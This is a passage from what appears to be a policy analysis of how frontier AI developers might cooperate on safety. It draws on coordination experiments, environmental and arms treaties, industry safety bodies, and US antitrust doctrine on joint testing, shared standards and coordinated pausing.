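Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump will still be president. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republicans to join them in overriding him, and 56 Senate Democrats would need 11. Some Republicans may be willing to negotiate.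 WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

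## What coordination research in other fields shows

Supporters of narrow cooperation hope that small agreements will grow into large ones. In other fields some have, while others stalled or took the place of more ambitious ones. Economists have studied the problem in laboratory experiments and political scientists in treaties, and several dangerous industries have set up their own safety bodies. None of these cases matches AI exactly, so their value depends on whether the conditions behind each result also hold among AI developers.

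### Coordination as a means

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If two activities don't affect each other, there is nothing to coordinate. In an earlier version of the definition, quoted in AcaWiki's *What is coordination theory and how can it help design cooperative work*, people perform the activities "to achieve a goal". Coordination is therefore a means to an end, and its best form depends on the dependencies being managed.

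Malone and Crowston match common kinds of dependency with ways of managing them. The table lists four, each with an invented example from AI.

| Dependency | Ways of managing it | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Several activities need the same scarce resource | First come, first served; priority order; bidding | Six developers want the same outside tester in the same month |
| One activity has to finish before another starts | Notification, sequencing, tracking | A safeguard has to work before the model's release |
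| One party has to be able to use what another produces | Standardization, asking the users | Developer A has to understand developer B's test score |
| Activities have to happen at the same time | Scheduling, synchronization | Two developers will pause only if both do |

This supports Hubinger's complaint about efforts to improve coordination in general, since they don't identify any dependency to manage. It doesn't favor small agreements, though. Two developers can compare scores by themselves, but if any one of six could cause a disaster, the dependency involves all six.

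Malone and Crowston also treat choosing goals as part of coordination, so a meeting with no fixed agenda isn't necessarily a waste of time. Their framework is less helpful for understanding motives. They note that a programmer controls the incentives of a program's parts, whereas people's motives are complex and often conflict. Knowing that two developers must pause together doesn't explain why either would want to.

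### The minimum-effort game

Even people who all want the same result can fail to reach it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with a game in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player's payoff in each round, in dollars, is:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

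Each player earns 1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 0.10. Nobody gains by doing less than the rest, because a player who drops from 7 to 6 while the others stay at 7 saves 0.10 in effort but loses 0.20 from the lower minimum. The game is a version of the stag hunt with seven levels, and the only risk in choosing a high number is that someone else will choose a low one.

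That danger was enough to ruin cooperation in large groups. In all seven sessions with 14 to 16 players, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third, while 12 of 14 pairs that stayed together reached 7. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) combines these results with later ones from similar games. The table gives the lowest effort in each group's fifth round.

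| Players | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A short calculation helps explain why group size matters so much. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain, while choosing 7 earns 1.30 if all the others choose 7 and 0.10 if they don't. Choosing 7 therefore earns more on average only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a pair, this requires just over 50% confidence in the other player. If the others choose independently, it requires about 87% confidence in each of the other five players in a group of six, and about 95% in each of the other 14 in a group of 15.

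Small group size alone wasn't enough for coordination either. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) found no clear trend in players' choices when the experimenters gave them a new partner each round.

Another part of the experiment suggests that easy successes may not build lasting trust. Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort for some of the large groups, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. By the fifth round, 96% of players chose 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of these same players were choosing 1 within five rounds, despite having just cooperated almost perfectly. If developers behave similarly, a joint test that costs them little may not make them more willing to accept a costly delay.

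Most frontier developers deal with the same few rivals repeatedly, as the fixed pairs did. They can also talk, which the players couldn't, although Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even with communication. In the game, one careless player wipes out the benefit of everyone else's effort, whereas care by three of six AI developers still removes part of the risk. The game also has no temptation to defect, so it is a better model of adopting a shared method than of slowing down. It suggests that even a shared method can fail to spread among six developers.

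In a related game, players did best by staying close to the group's median effort, and groups of nine almost always settled on the first round's median. A group that began at a median of 4 stayed there and earned 1.00 each per round, although each player would have earned 1.30 if everyone had chosen 7. A test method that two leading developers choose in a hurry could persist in the same way. Other developers might adopt it because it is already common, and then none would have a reason to switch alone to a better one.

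### Growing a group from two

Weber tested whether a large group could do better if it began as a pair. His payoffs were all 0.40 lower, which doesn't change what players gain by switching from one effort to another. Five groups started with all 12 members, and each ended with a lowest effort of 1. Twelve other groups started with two members and grew to 12 over 22 rounds, almost always by one person at a time. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In the other three, newcomers knew nothing of the group's past.

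In all three groups with uninformed newcomers, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three kept the lowest effort at 7 up to 12 members, and two more settled at 3 or 5. The other four fell to 1, one of them only after it had reached full size. Even those four did better while growing than large groups usually do.

So growth helped, but it failed nearly half the time under quite favorable conditions. The difference between grown groups and those that started large is also only suggestive (*p* < 0.1) when each group is counted as one observation, as it should be because its members influence one another.

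Weber's theory is that members use the last result to predict the next one and become more confident with experience. An informed newcomer makes the same prediction, but an uninformed one might do anything. Existing members know this, so they become less confident. About 70% of the falls in the lowest effort came in a round when somebody joined. One group came to expect the lowest effort to fall by 1 whenever the group grew, and its members lowered their choices in advance.

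For AI developers, this suggests that a newcomer needs to see whether earlier members kept their word. The joint tests of 2025 allow this because OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings, but most of the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing doesn't. Members could show that they kept their word without revealing the secrets they exchange. Weber's newcomers saw a single number per round, and a safety body could similarly publish the lowest standard any member had met, without naming the member.

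The experiment's speed would be harder for AI developers to reproduce. If a round is one major model release and developers make three a year, 22 rounds would take more than seven years. A group could reach six members sooner than 12, but not much sooner if it waits for a stable record before each addition. In a separate experiment, Weber let participants acting as managers decide when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two started again more slowly and succeeded.

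Groups may also grow more successfully if members can choose whom to work with. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave or merge groups in a similar game where larger groups could earn more. Efficient large groups came to dominate most of the communities in the study. They grew from small groups whose members made the greatest effort and didn't panic when effort occasionally dipped. AI developers can also choose their partners, but the developers they leave out can still cause harm.

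### Agreements that are easy to keep

Governments can be tempted to break treaties, a problem the minimum-effort game leaves out. Several researchers had found that governments usually keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. They blamed most breaches on vague texts, a lack of resources or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation and technical help over punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments usually comply but doubt that this makes enforcement unnecessary. Governments may keep their treaties because they sign ones that are easy to keep.

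One way to measure a treaty's depth is by how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. On this measure, many arms treaties were shallow. SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%, much as both countries had planned.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because members gain more by cheating on them. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Real trade agreements have followed a similar pattern. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade authorized sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created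 the World Trade Organization, which authorizes retaliation unless all members object.

The AI commitments of 2023 fit this account well, since companies did best on the promises that required the least of them. Good compliance with a narrow AI agreement would therefore reveal little without an estimate of what the developers would have done anyway. A simple check is to ask whether any member delayed or changed a product because of the agreement.

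Developers could retaliate against a cheat by going back to racing, but this threat deters cheating only if further rounds are likely enough. Suppose the payoffs are those in the collective-action table and each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another. A developer that always cooperates expects a total of 2/(1 − *d*). One that defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, so it expects 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good only if *d* is two thirds or more. So if a developer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the race will end before the next round, the threat of renewed racing won't stop it from defecting. Rapid progress in AI makes that belief more likely.

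Retaliation also requires somebody to notice the breach. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Downs and colleagues cite evidence that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about or suspected.

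Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a country's security. AI developers have the same difficulty with their trade secrets. Proving that a developer isn't secretly training a stronger model, for example, could require access to its computing records and research plans.

### Why an agreement can stop at three

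*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no higher authority enforces. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett found that a treaty with many members may be impossible to sustain, or sustainable only when it achieves little more than having no treaty would.

A simple version of his argument uses six developers instead of countries. Each unit of safety work by any developer adds 1 to the payoff of each of the six, and doing *q* units reduces a developer's own payoff by *q*²/2. A developer acting alone does one unit, because a second would reduce its payoff by more than it adds. If *k* developers agree to maximize their joint payoff, each does *k* units. The table compares a member's payoff from staying with its payoff from leaving, if the remaining members then reduce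 their work to match their smaller number.

| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 25.5 |

Each developer gets 5.5 with no agreement and would get 18 if all six joined. But any one of them could then get 25.5 by leaving and benefiting from the others' safety work. The largest stable agreement has three members. A fourth developer stays out because it would get 10 by joining and already gets 11.5 outside. In this version of the model, the limit is three whether there are six developers or sixty.

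The number does not carry over literally to real developers, who differ in size, care about their reputations and can respond to defection over time. But the result seriously challenges the idea that success attracts members. In Weber's experiment, a group's success makes joining more attractive, whereas here it makes staying out more attractive because outsiders get the safety without contributing.

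Cooperation among AI developers is closer to one or the other of these, depending on the activity. A shared format for incident reports becomes more useful to each developer as others adopt it, so its use could spread the way effort did in Weber's groups. Costly work to prevent a disaster benefits everyone, including developers that don't join, so an agreement on such work could stall at a few members unless somebody changes what developers can expect if they stay out.

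### Breadth and depth

Another worry is that adding reluctant members will weaken an agreement. Gilligan explains the usual argument with 11 countries ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. If all 11 join and vote on one limit, the sixth country's preference sets it, because that is the median. If only the five most willing join, the third country's preference sets a stricter limit. This seems to favor starting with a small group.

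But Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the conclusion depends on giving every member the same limit. When members can negotiate different limits, a reluctant country can promise a small cut without reducing anyone else's. The trade-off then disappears in his model, and leaving countries out only loses the cuts they would have made.

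A single danger threshold for all AI developers would have the problem that Gilligan describes, because the least willing developer would press for a lax one. Audits, reporting duties and safety spending can vary between developers, and the FRONTIER Act's three tiers use this flexibility. But hidden information makes tailored duties easier to abuse, because every developer has a reason to claim that its costs are unusually high.

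Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every country the same agreement wastes incentives because countries' compliance costs differ, while making a separate agreement with each multiplies negotiating costs. Six developers would need 15 agreements to cover every pair. A single agreement with different duties for different members would probably be cheaper.

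Other research suggests that the trade-off depends on the kind of depth and on whether an agreement is the group's first. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue that depth has several dimensions, so a simple choice between depth and participation is probably misleading. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups struggle to reach deep first trade agreements because their members want different things, but they expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. This gives some support to starting with a small group, though trade negotiators can deny outsiders the benefits of a deal, and AI developers can't deny outsiders the benefit of a lower risk of disaster.

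### How the Montreal Protocol widened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is probably the best-known example of a narrow agreement that expanded. At first it controlled eight chemicals and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main group, the CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs and added more chemicals, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

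The Montreal Protocol dealt with a narrow subject but covered most of the problem from the start. Gilligan notes that the 29 countries and the European Community that belonged to it when it took effect in 1989 accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement on one dangerous capability among nearly all the developers able to produce it, which is much broader coverage than a test shared by two companies.

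Downs and colleagues are skeptical about the original protocol. They quote Barrett's judgement that it may not have improved much on what countries would have done without it, and note that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. This criticism applies mainly to the early years. A shallow first agreement may still be useful if it can be strengthened later. The first treaty created regular meetings and a procedure for tightening the limits, which members used once industry had developed substitutes and the scientific evidence had improved.

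Growth also depended on incentives to join. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. China and India joined after the fund was agreed. These measures addressed the problem in Barrett's model by making joining more attractive than staying out.

AI developers so far have few of the conditions that helped countries phase out CFCs. A company that stays out of a safety agreement can still buy chips and sell its models in most countries. A dangerous general-purpose model also has no cheap substitute, although a developer can sometimes remove one dangerous ability and keep the rest. CFCs were also easier to monitor than AI training, because relatively few factories made them and governments could record production and trade.

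### Industry safety bodies

Companies in the chemical, nuclear and airline industries have all cooperated on safety while answering to the same public. Their results differ a lot.

American chemical companies adopted a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to accept common principles and codes of practice. The program began with no independent checks and no explicit penalties for members that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used public data on toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. It found that the more heavily polluting companies were more likely to belong, and that members improved more slowly than non-members.

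Members might have improved even more slowly without Responsible Care, so the second finding doesn't prove that the program made anyone worse. But it is strong evidence against relying on a shared reputation alone, because a company could benefit from the program's good name without doing the work. AI developers also share a reputation. There are far fewer of them, so each is easier to watch, but the public has no equivalent of the pollution data that let King and Lenox measure the program's results.

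American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how teams that include staff from other companies inspect and grade each plant. The institute keeps the grades confidential but tells chief executives how their companies compare. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

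Rees credits the institute with greatly improving how operators think about safety, but he also stresses the role of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would act. The institute then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

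Embedded AI evaluators and the proposed standards body, SAFA, resemble the institute in some ways, but nuclear operators had three advantages. Most were local monopolies, so they lost few customers by sharing what they knew. Their reactors changed slowly, so inspectors could use the same knowledge for years. They had a regulator that could close a plant. American AI developers compete directly, release new models every few months and have no federal regulator with that power. Like the nuclear operators, they fear being punished for another company's accident. Rees thinks this fear held the nuclear operators together.

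Aviation has the clearest measured results. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together American airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began work in the late 1990s, aiming to cut the risk of death in commercial flying by 80% in ten years. Its members identified the causes of past accidents and ranked possible remedies by how much risk they would remove and what they would cost. They then tracked whether airlines and manufacturers carried out the chosen remedies.

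The FAA says the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It gives the Commercial Aviation Safety Team only part of the credit, alongside newer aircraft and regulation, such as the FAA's requirement that many aircraft carry terrain-warning systems. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one bad year can change the figures a great deal.

Sharing data didn't prevent every failure. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing records contained thousands of earlier close approaches between airplanes and helicopters at that airport, but nobody had acted on them in time.

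The team's method is the part AI developers could most easily copy. The team started with specific harms, chose remedies and measured the outcome. But it had decades of accident reports from independent investigators, while AI has few serious incidents and companies describe many of those themselves. A developer that withholds a dangerous model might also give up a better product, which an airline rarely has to do to avoid a crash.

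### When narrow agreements widen

A narrow agreement can also reduce the demand for a broad one. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most nuclear tests in the air, which had spread radioactive fallout and caused widespread protest. With the fallout largely gone, public pressure faded, and the main nuclear powers kept testing underground and continued the arms race. A treaty against all nuclear tests wasn't ready for signature until 1996 and has never taken effect. The narrow treaty was still worth having because it removed a real harm.

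An agreement among AI developers on pathogen tests would be less likely to have this effect if they said which dangers it left out and set a date for deciding what to cover next.

The agreements that widened shared several conditions, though to varying degrees. The table compares these conditions with the position of AI developers in early December 2026.

| Condition | Where it helped | Among AI developers |
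|---|---|---|
| Newcomers can see whether members kept their word | Weber's growing groups | Partly, through published tests, but most sharing is private |
| Staying outside has a cost | Montreal Protocol | Little cost so far |
| Members can take on different duties | Montreal Protocol | Present in EU law and the FRONTIER Act, undecided for SAFA |
| Somebody independent measures the results | Aviation | Auditors due by 31 December, but each company chooses its own |
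| Penalties grow with the duties | World trade, nuclear power | In Europe, but not in the voluntary American agreements |
| There is time to build a record | All of the cases that grew | Doubtful if progress stays this fast |

There are few frontier developers and they deal with each other regularly, which helps them cooperate. The most important missing condition is probably a disadvantage for developers that don't take part.

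Governments could make it costly to stay outside a safety agreement by buying only from developers that accept independent audits. Insurers could charge higher premiums to developers that refuse audits, as the nuclear operators' insurer does with poorly graded plants. Developers could also put pressure on an outsider themselves, for example by jointly refusing to work with its suppliers, but the agreement would then start to look like a cartel. They don't need to organize such a boycott if a government or insurer independently decides to apply the pressure.

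## Where United States antitrust law draws the line

A joint boycott of an outsider's suppliers would be an obvious antitrust risk, but most cooperation on safety is nothing like that. A court hearing a challenge under Section 1 of the Sherman Act first asks whether the companies made an agreement, and then whether to apply the per se rule or the rule of reason. An intermediate test, the "quick look", applies to agreements that anyone with a basic knowledge of economics would expect to harm customers. Under this test, the companies must justify the agreement before the other side has proved its effects in detail.

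American courts don't appear to have ruled yet on any of the five forms of cooperation among AI developers, so the table gives the most likely rulings based on cases from other industries.

| Form | Probable rule | Facts that would change the answer | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason | The companies also exchange prices, release dates or product plans | Fairly settled |
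| Joint testing | Rule of reason | They agree what each will do after a bad result | Fairly settled in principle |
| Shared method or threshold | Rule of reason | They promise not to release models above the threshold | Settled for methods, less so for thresholds |
| Common standard | Rule of reason | Rivals rig the process, or members jointly cut off anyone who fails | Principles settled, but results depend heavily on the facts |
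| Coordinated delay | Per se rule or quick look | A law requires the delay, or each company decides alone | Choice of rule unsettled, but the risk is high under any of them |

### Sharing findings and testing models

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that information exchanges between competitors aren't illegal per se, because some make a market more competitive. It named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the main considerations. The industry's structure counts against AI developers, because rivals can align their conduct more easily when there are only a few of them. But the nature of the information can count in their favor, since a warning that a safeguard has failed has little to do with prices or launch dates.

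Joint testing of an unreleased model reveals more. Felstead points out that a competitor with access to the model may be able to infer sensitive information that the developer hasn't disclosed. If developer A tests developer B's nearly finished model in June, A can guess that B will sell it by autumn and adjust its own plans. B could reduce this risk by using an outside tester, or by limiting access to A's employees who have no say over A's products.

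Both activities would probably pass the rule of reason if each company decided alone what to do with the results. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and the sharing of threat information lawful. Felstead also thinks courts would uphold most joint safety work, but he gives examples of how it could become illegal. Two developers might set a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford safety research, or they might agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating effort. Courts would treat the minimum price as price-fixing and the split as market allocation, and the per se rule covers both.

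### The carmakers accused of slowing pollution controls

A joint technical project can also become a way to slow safety work. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete over devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had a joint research program and shared their patents on such devices. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates they chose together.

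The companies settled later that year without a trial or an admission of guilt. The consent decree, a court order the parties agree to, barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about those controls. It also required them to license the shared patents free of charge, and for ten years it restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission and safety standards.

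A consent decree doesn't set a precedent, and the government never had to prove its allegations. But the case against the carmakers is probably the closest American parallel to a dispute about the pace of AI development, since it concerned how fast rivals would improve a product. The important difference is that the carmakers allegedly held back a safeguard, whereas AI developers who paused would hold back the dangerous product itself.

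The decree is therefore more a warning about common standards than about pauses. If six developers agree that none of them will add a costly safeguard until all are ready, their minimum standard also becomes a maximum. They could avoid this by stating in the standard that any developer may exceed its requirements, adopt safeguards before the others, and advertise that it has done so.

### Abuse of safety standards

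Courts generally accept that competitors may write safety standards together, but competitors can also use a standard to keep out a rival. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner, and the American Gas Association twice declined to give it a seal of approval. Utilities then refused to supply gas for the burner. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the association's tests weren't objective, and that makers of competing burners influenced the tests. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, although excluding one small manufacturer would hardly have affected the market as a whole.

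The utilities' joint refusal to supply gas was crucial. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled for an institute that had been slow to certify a new kind of oil-well rod, because buyers were still free to use the rod without certification. Later Supreme Court decisions have narrowed the per se rule against boycotts, mainly to groups that have market power or control something their competitors need.

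The planned standards body, SAFA, would therefore face fairly little legal risk if it refused to certify a model, provided that its tests were fair and customers were free to ignore the result. But Google sells computing power to other developers. If it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to cut off any developer that failed SAFA's tests, the arrangement would look much more like the one in *Radiant Burners*. Google would face less legal risk if it made that decision alone.

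The way members adopt a standard matters too. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a private set of safety rules that many state and local governments adopt as law. An expert panel had approved adding plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the change at its annual meeting. They won 394 to 390. A jury awarded a maker of plastic conduit $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the award.

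The steel companies said they were worried about toxic fumes from burning plastic, but even a sincere worry didn't give them the right to pack the meeting. The Court said that competitors may set standards together only on the understanding that the process is nonpartisan. It had already held a standards body itself liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), after volunteers on the body's committees used its name to suggest that a rival's boiler device was unsafe.

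Those decisions give SAFA good reason to publish its evidence, allow appeals and keep any company from voting on a competitor's model. They also strengthen the position of the open-model developers who fear having little say. If three closed-model companies chose a threshold without them, and open models could never meet it, the threshold would risk a lawsuit even if it were scientifically sound.

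### Agreements to limit output

Other forms of cooperation are fairly safe under antitrust law because each company remains free to set its own development timetable, and an agreed pause removes that freedom. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would see an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, even if the companies had the same motive for both.

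The leading decision on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sports, limited how many football games could be televised and how often each college could appear. The Supreme Court wrote that price-fixing and output limits are ordinarily illegal per se. It applied the rule of reason to the football plan only because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some restrictions, such as the rules of the game. It still struck the plan down, because the cap reduced the number of games viewers could watch and raised the price of broadcasting them without improving the sport.

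AI developers could try to use the same exception by arguing that the industry needs some joint restraint to survive, because one disaster could destroy public trust or lead to a ban. But unlike a football league, which has no product until its members agree on the rules, AI companies already sell competing models without any such agreement.

Felstead also cites *NCAA* for the idea that courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, but the Court said in *NCAA* that its decision didn't rest on a lack of experience. Other decisions support the idea that judges should understand a practice before condemning it per se. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), which concerned maximum fees for doctors, the Court held that judges' limited experience with health care was not a reason to suspend the rule against price-fixing. A pause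 triggered by a failed safety test is a newer kind of agreement than a maximum fee, so it is still an open question whether courts would apply the per se rule to it.

An agreement to pause AI development might be unlawful even if the developers won that argument. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and careless designs that endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court didn't need to decide whether bidding was dangerous, because it held that even under the rule of reason, competitors can't defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

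Developers would do better to argue that the agreement helps competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a quick look was not enough to condemn a dentists' association's limits on advertising, partly because patients have trouble judging the quality of dental care and the limits might have protected them from misleading claims. Buyers of AI have a similar problem, so developers could argue that a common test helps customers compare products and rewards the safer ones. This argument works well for tests and disclosure but poorly for a pause, which gives customers nothing new to compare.

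### Is catastrophic risk different?

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI differs in kind from engineering. The possible harm is catastrophic, and most victims would have no dealings with the developers. Competition can improve safety when customers bear the risk, because they can switch suppliers. People who never bought an AI model can't do that, so a court might be more lenient towards a pause that depends on an independent test.

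The distinction isn't clean, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' society argued on behalf of the public. The Court answered that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can also seriously harm the public. It said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

AI developers defending a pause would still have some better facts than the engineers did. The engineers banned early discussion of fees for every project, simple or complex, with no end date. A pause could cover only models that had failed a specific test, and last only until a safeguard worked. Legal liability gives engineers a reason to be careful, but it would be of little use after an AI disaster so large that no developer could pay for the damage.

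Lower courts have occasionally been open to arguments about social benefits. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider whether an agreement among universities on financial aid had widened access for poorer students. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the association's argument that its social goals entitled it to special treatment, and said that such requests should go to Congress. The outsider argument therefore seems more likely to persuade legislators than judges.

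A safety justification could still affect the remedy. When a private plaintiff requests an injunction, the judge weighs the public interest, and few judges would want to order a company to resume training a model that had just failed a pathogen test. But the judge has no such discretion over damages once the plaintiff has proved a violation and the resulting loss.

### Coordinated pausing step by step

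The legal risk of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme isn't spread evenly across its steps.

Testing carries little antitrust risk, whether each developer tests its own model or they all use a shared method. Suppose developer A's model fails a test, and A stops training it, stops work on similar models and holds back related research. There is no agreement if A does this under its own policy, but if A promised developer B that it would, that promise already limits A's output, even though B hasn't stopped anything.

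The other developers then receive notice of the failure. If the notice names A, they also learn that A's next product will be late, which is competitively sensitive information. An outside tester could reduce this problem by describing the dangerous ability and the kind of model that showed it without naming the developer, though in a small industry the others might guess.

The scheme carries the greatest legal risk when B stops as well. B then holds back its model because a competitor's model failed, even though its own may not have. B also withholds related research, so the developers are limiting the spread of knowledge as well as the supply of products.

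Analyzing the danger and building safeguards together is much safer legally, because it is ordinary joint research. But the risk returns with the decision to resume. The developers' restart dates will differ if each resumes when its own safeguards pass an objective test. If they instead wait for one another and restart together, they have set a common schedule for improving their products, much as the government accused the carmakers of doing.

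Developers could keep the tests, the warnings and the joint research, and each decide independently whether to stop. This arrangement would probably be lawful, but a developer that stopped would have no assurance that the others would too.

Felstead's analysis of the scheme's four versions turns on what connects the developers.

| Version | What connects the developers | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
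| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on each of them | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | More defensible, but may still work like a coordinated limit on output |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another | Considerable risk under the per se rule |
| Legal requirement | A law that applies to them all | No violation |

Cooperation through a shared auditor is the hardest kind to classify. When competitors coordinate through a central party, lawyers call the arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The central party is the hub, its separate agreements with the competitors are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. Mondaq's *agentic ai future issues* explains that, traditionally, an arrangement without a rim doesn't break the law.

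Anthropic's embedded evaluators probably don't create a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Each company can admit evaluators on its own terms, and Holland & Knight notes that this step of Amodei's plan doesn't require competitors to coordinate. Alaga and Schuett's auditor is different because each developer promises to stop when another developer's model fails. A developer would have reason to sign such a contract only if the others signed similar ones, so a court could easily infer a rim. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.

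Appeals courts have disagreed in cases about hotels that use the same pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July the Third Circuit revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels, which had allegedly given current, nonpublic data to a shared platform and largely followed its recommendations. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Las Vegas hotels. The arguments in the two cases differed, but the antitrust risk of using a shared auditor depends partly on what data it receives, whether each developer knows that the others take part, and how closely they follow its instructions.

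OpenAI's charter contains a unilateral promise that falls partly outside these categories. It says that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" the rival's project. OpenAI could stop competing without another company's agreement, but it could hardly assist a rival that hadn't agreed to accept its help. Felstead therefore thinks the clause might become an illegal agreement if OpenAI carried it out. Nobody can be sure, because the clause is too vague about when it would apply.

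### Why a credible pause is evidence of an agreement

Under the payoffs in the collective-action table, a pause holds only if developers can detect and punish defection. The terms that allow them to do so also give a plaintiff most of the evidence it needs to prove an agreement.

| Feature of the pause | Why developers want it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each knows what the others have promised | It records the agreement and who joined it |
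| Duty to notify | The others know when to stop | It records communication between rivals about output |
| Verification | Nobody can secretly keep training | It shows that each relied on the others' restraint |
| Penalty for defection | Continuing becomes less attractive | It shows that members weren't free to decide alone |
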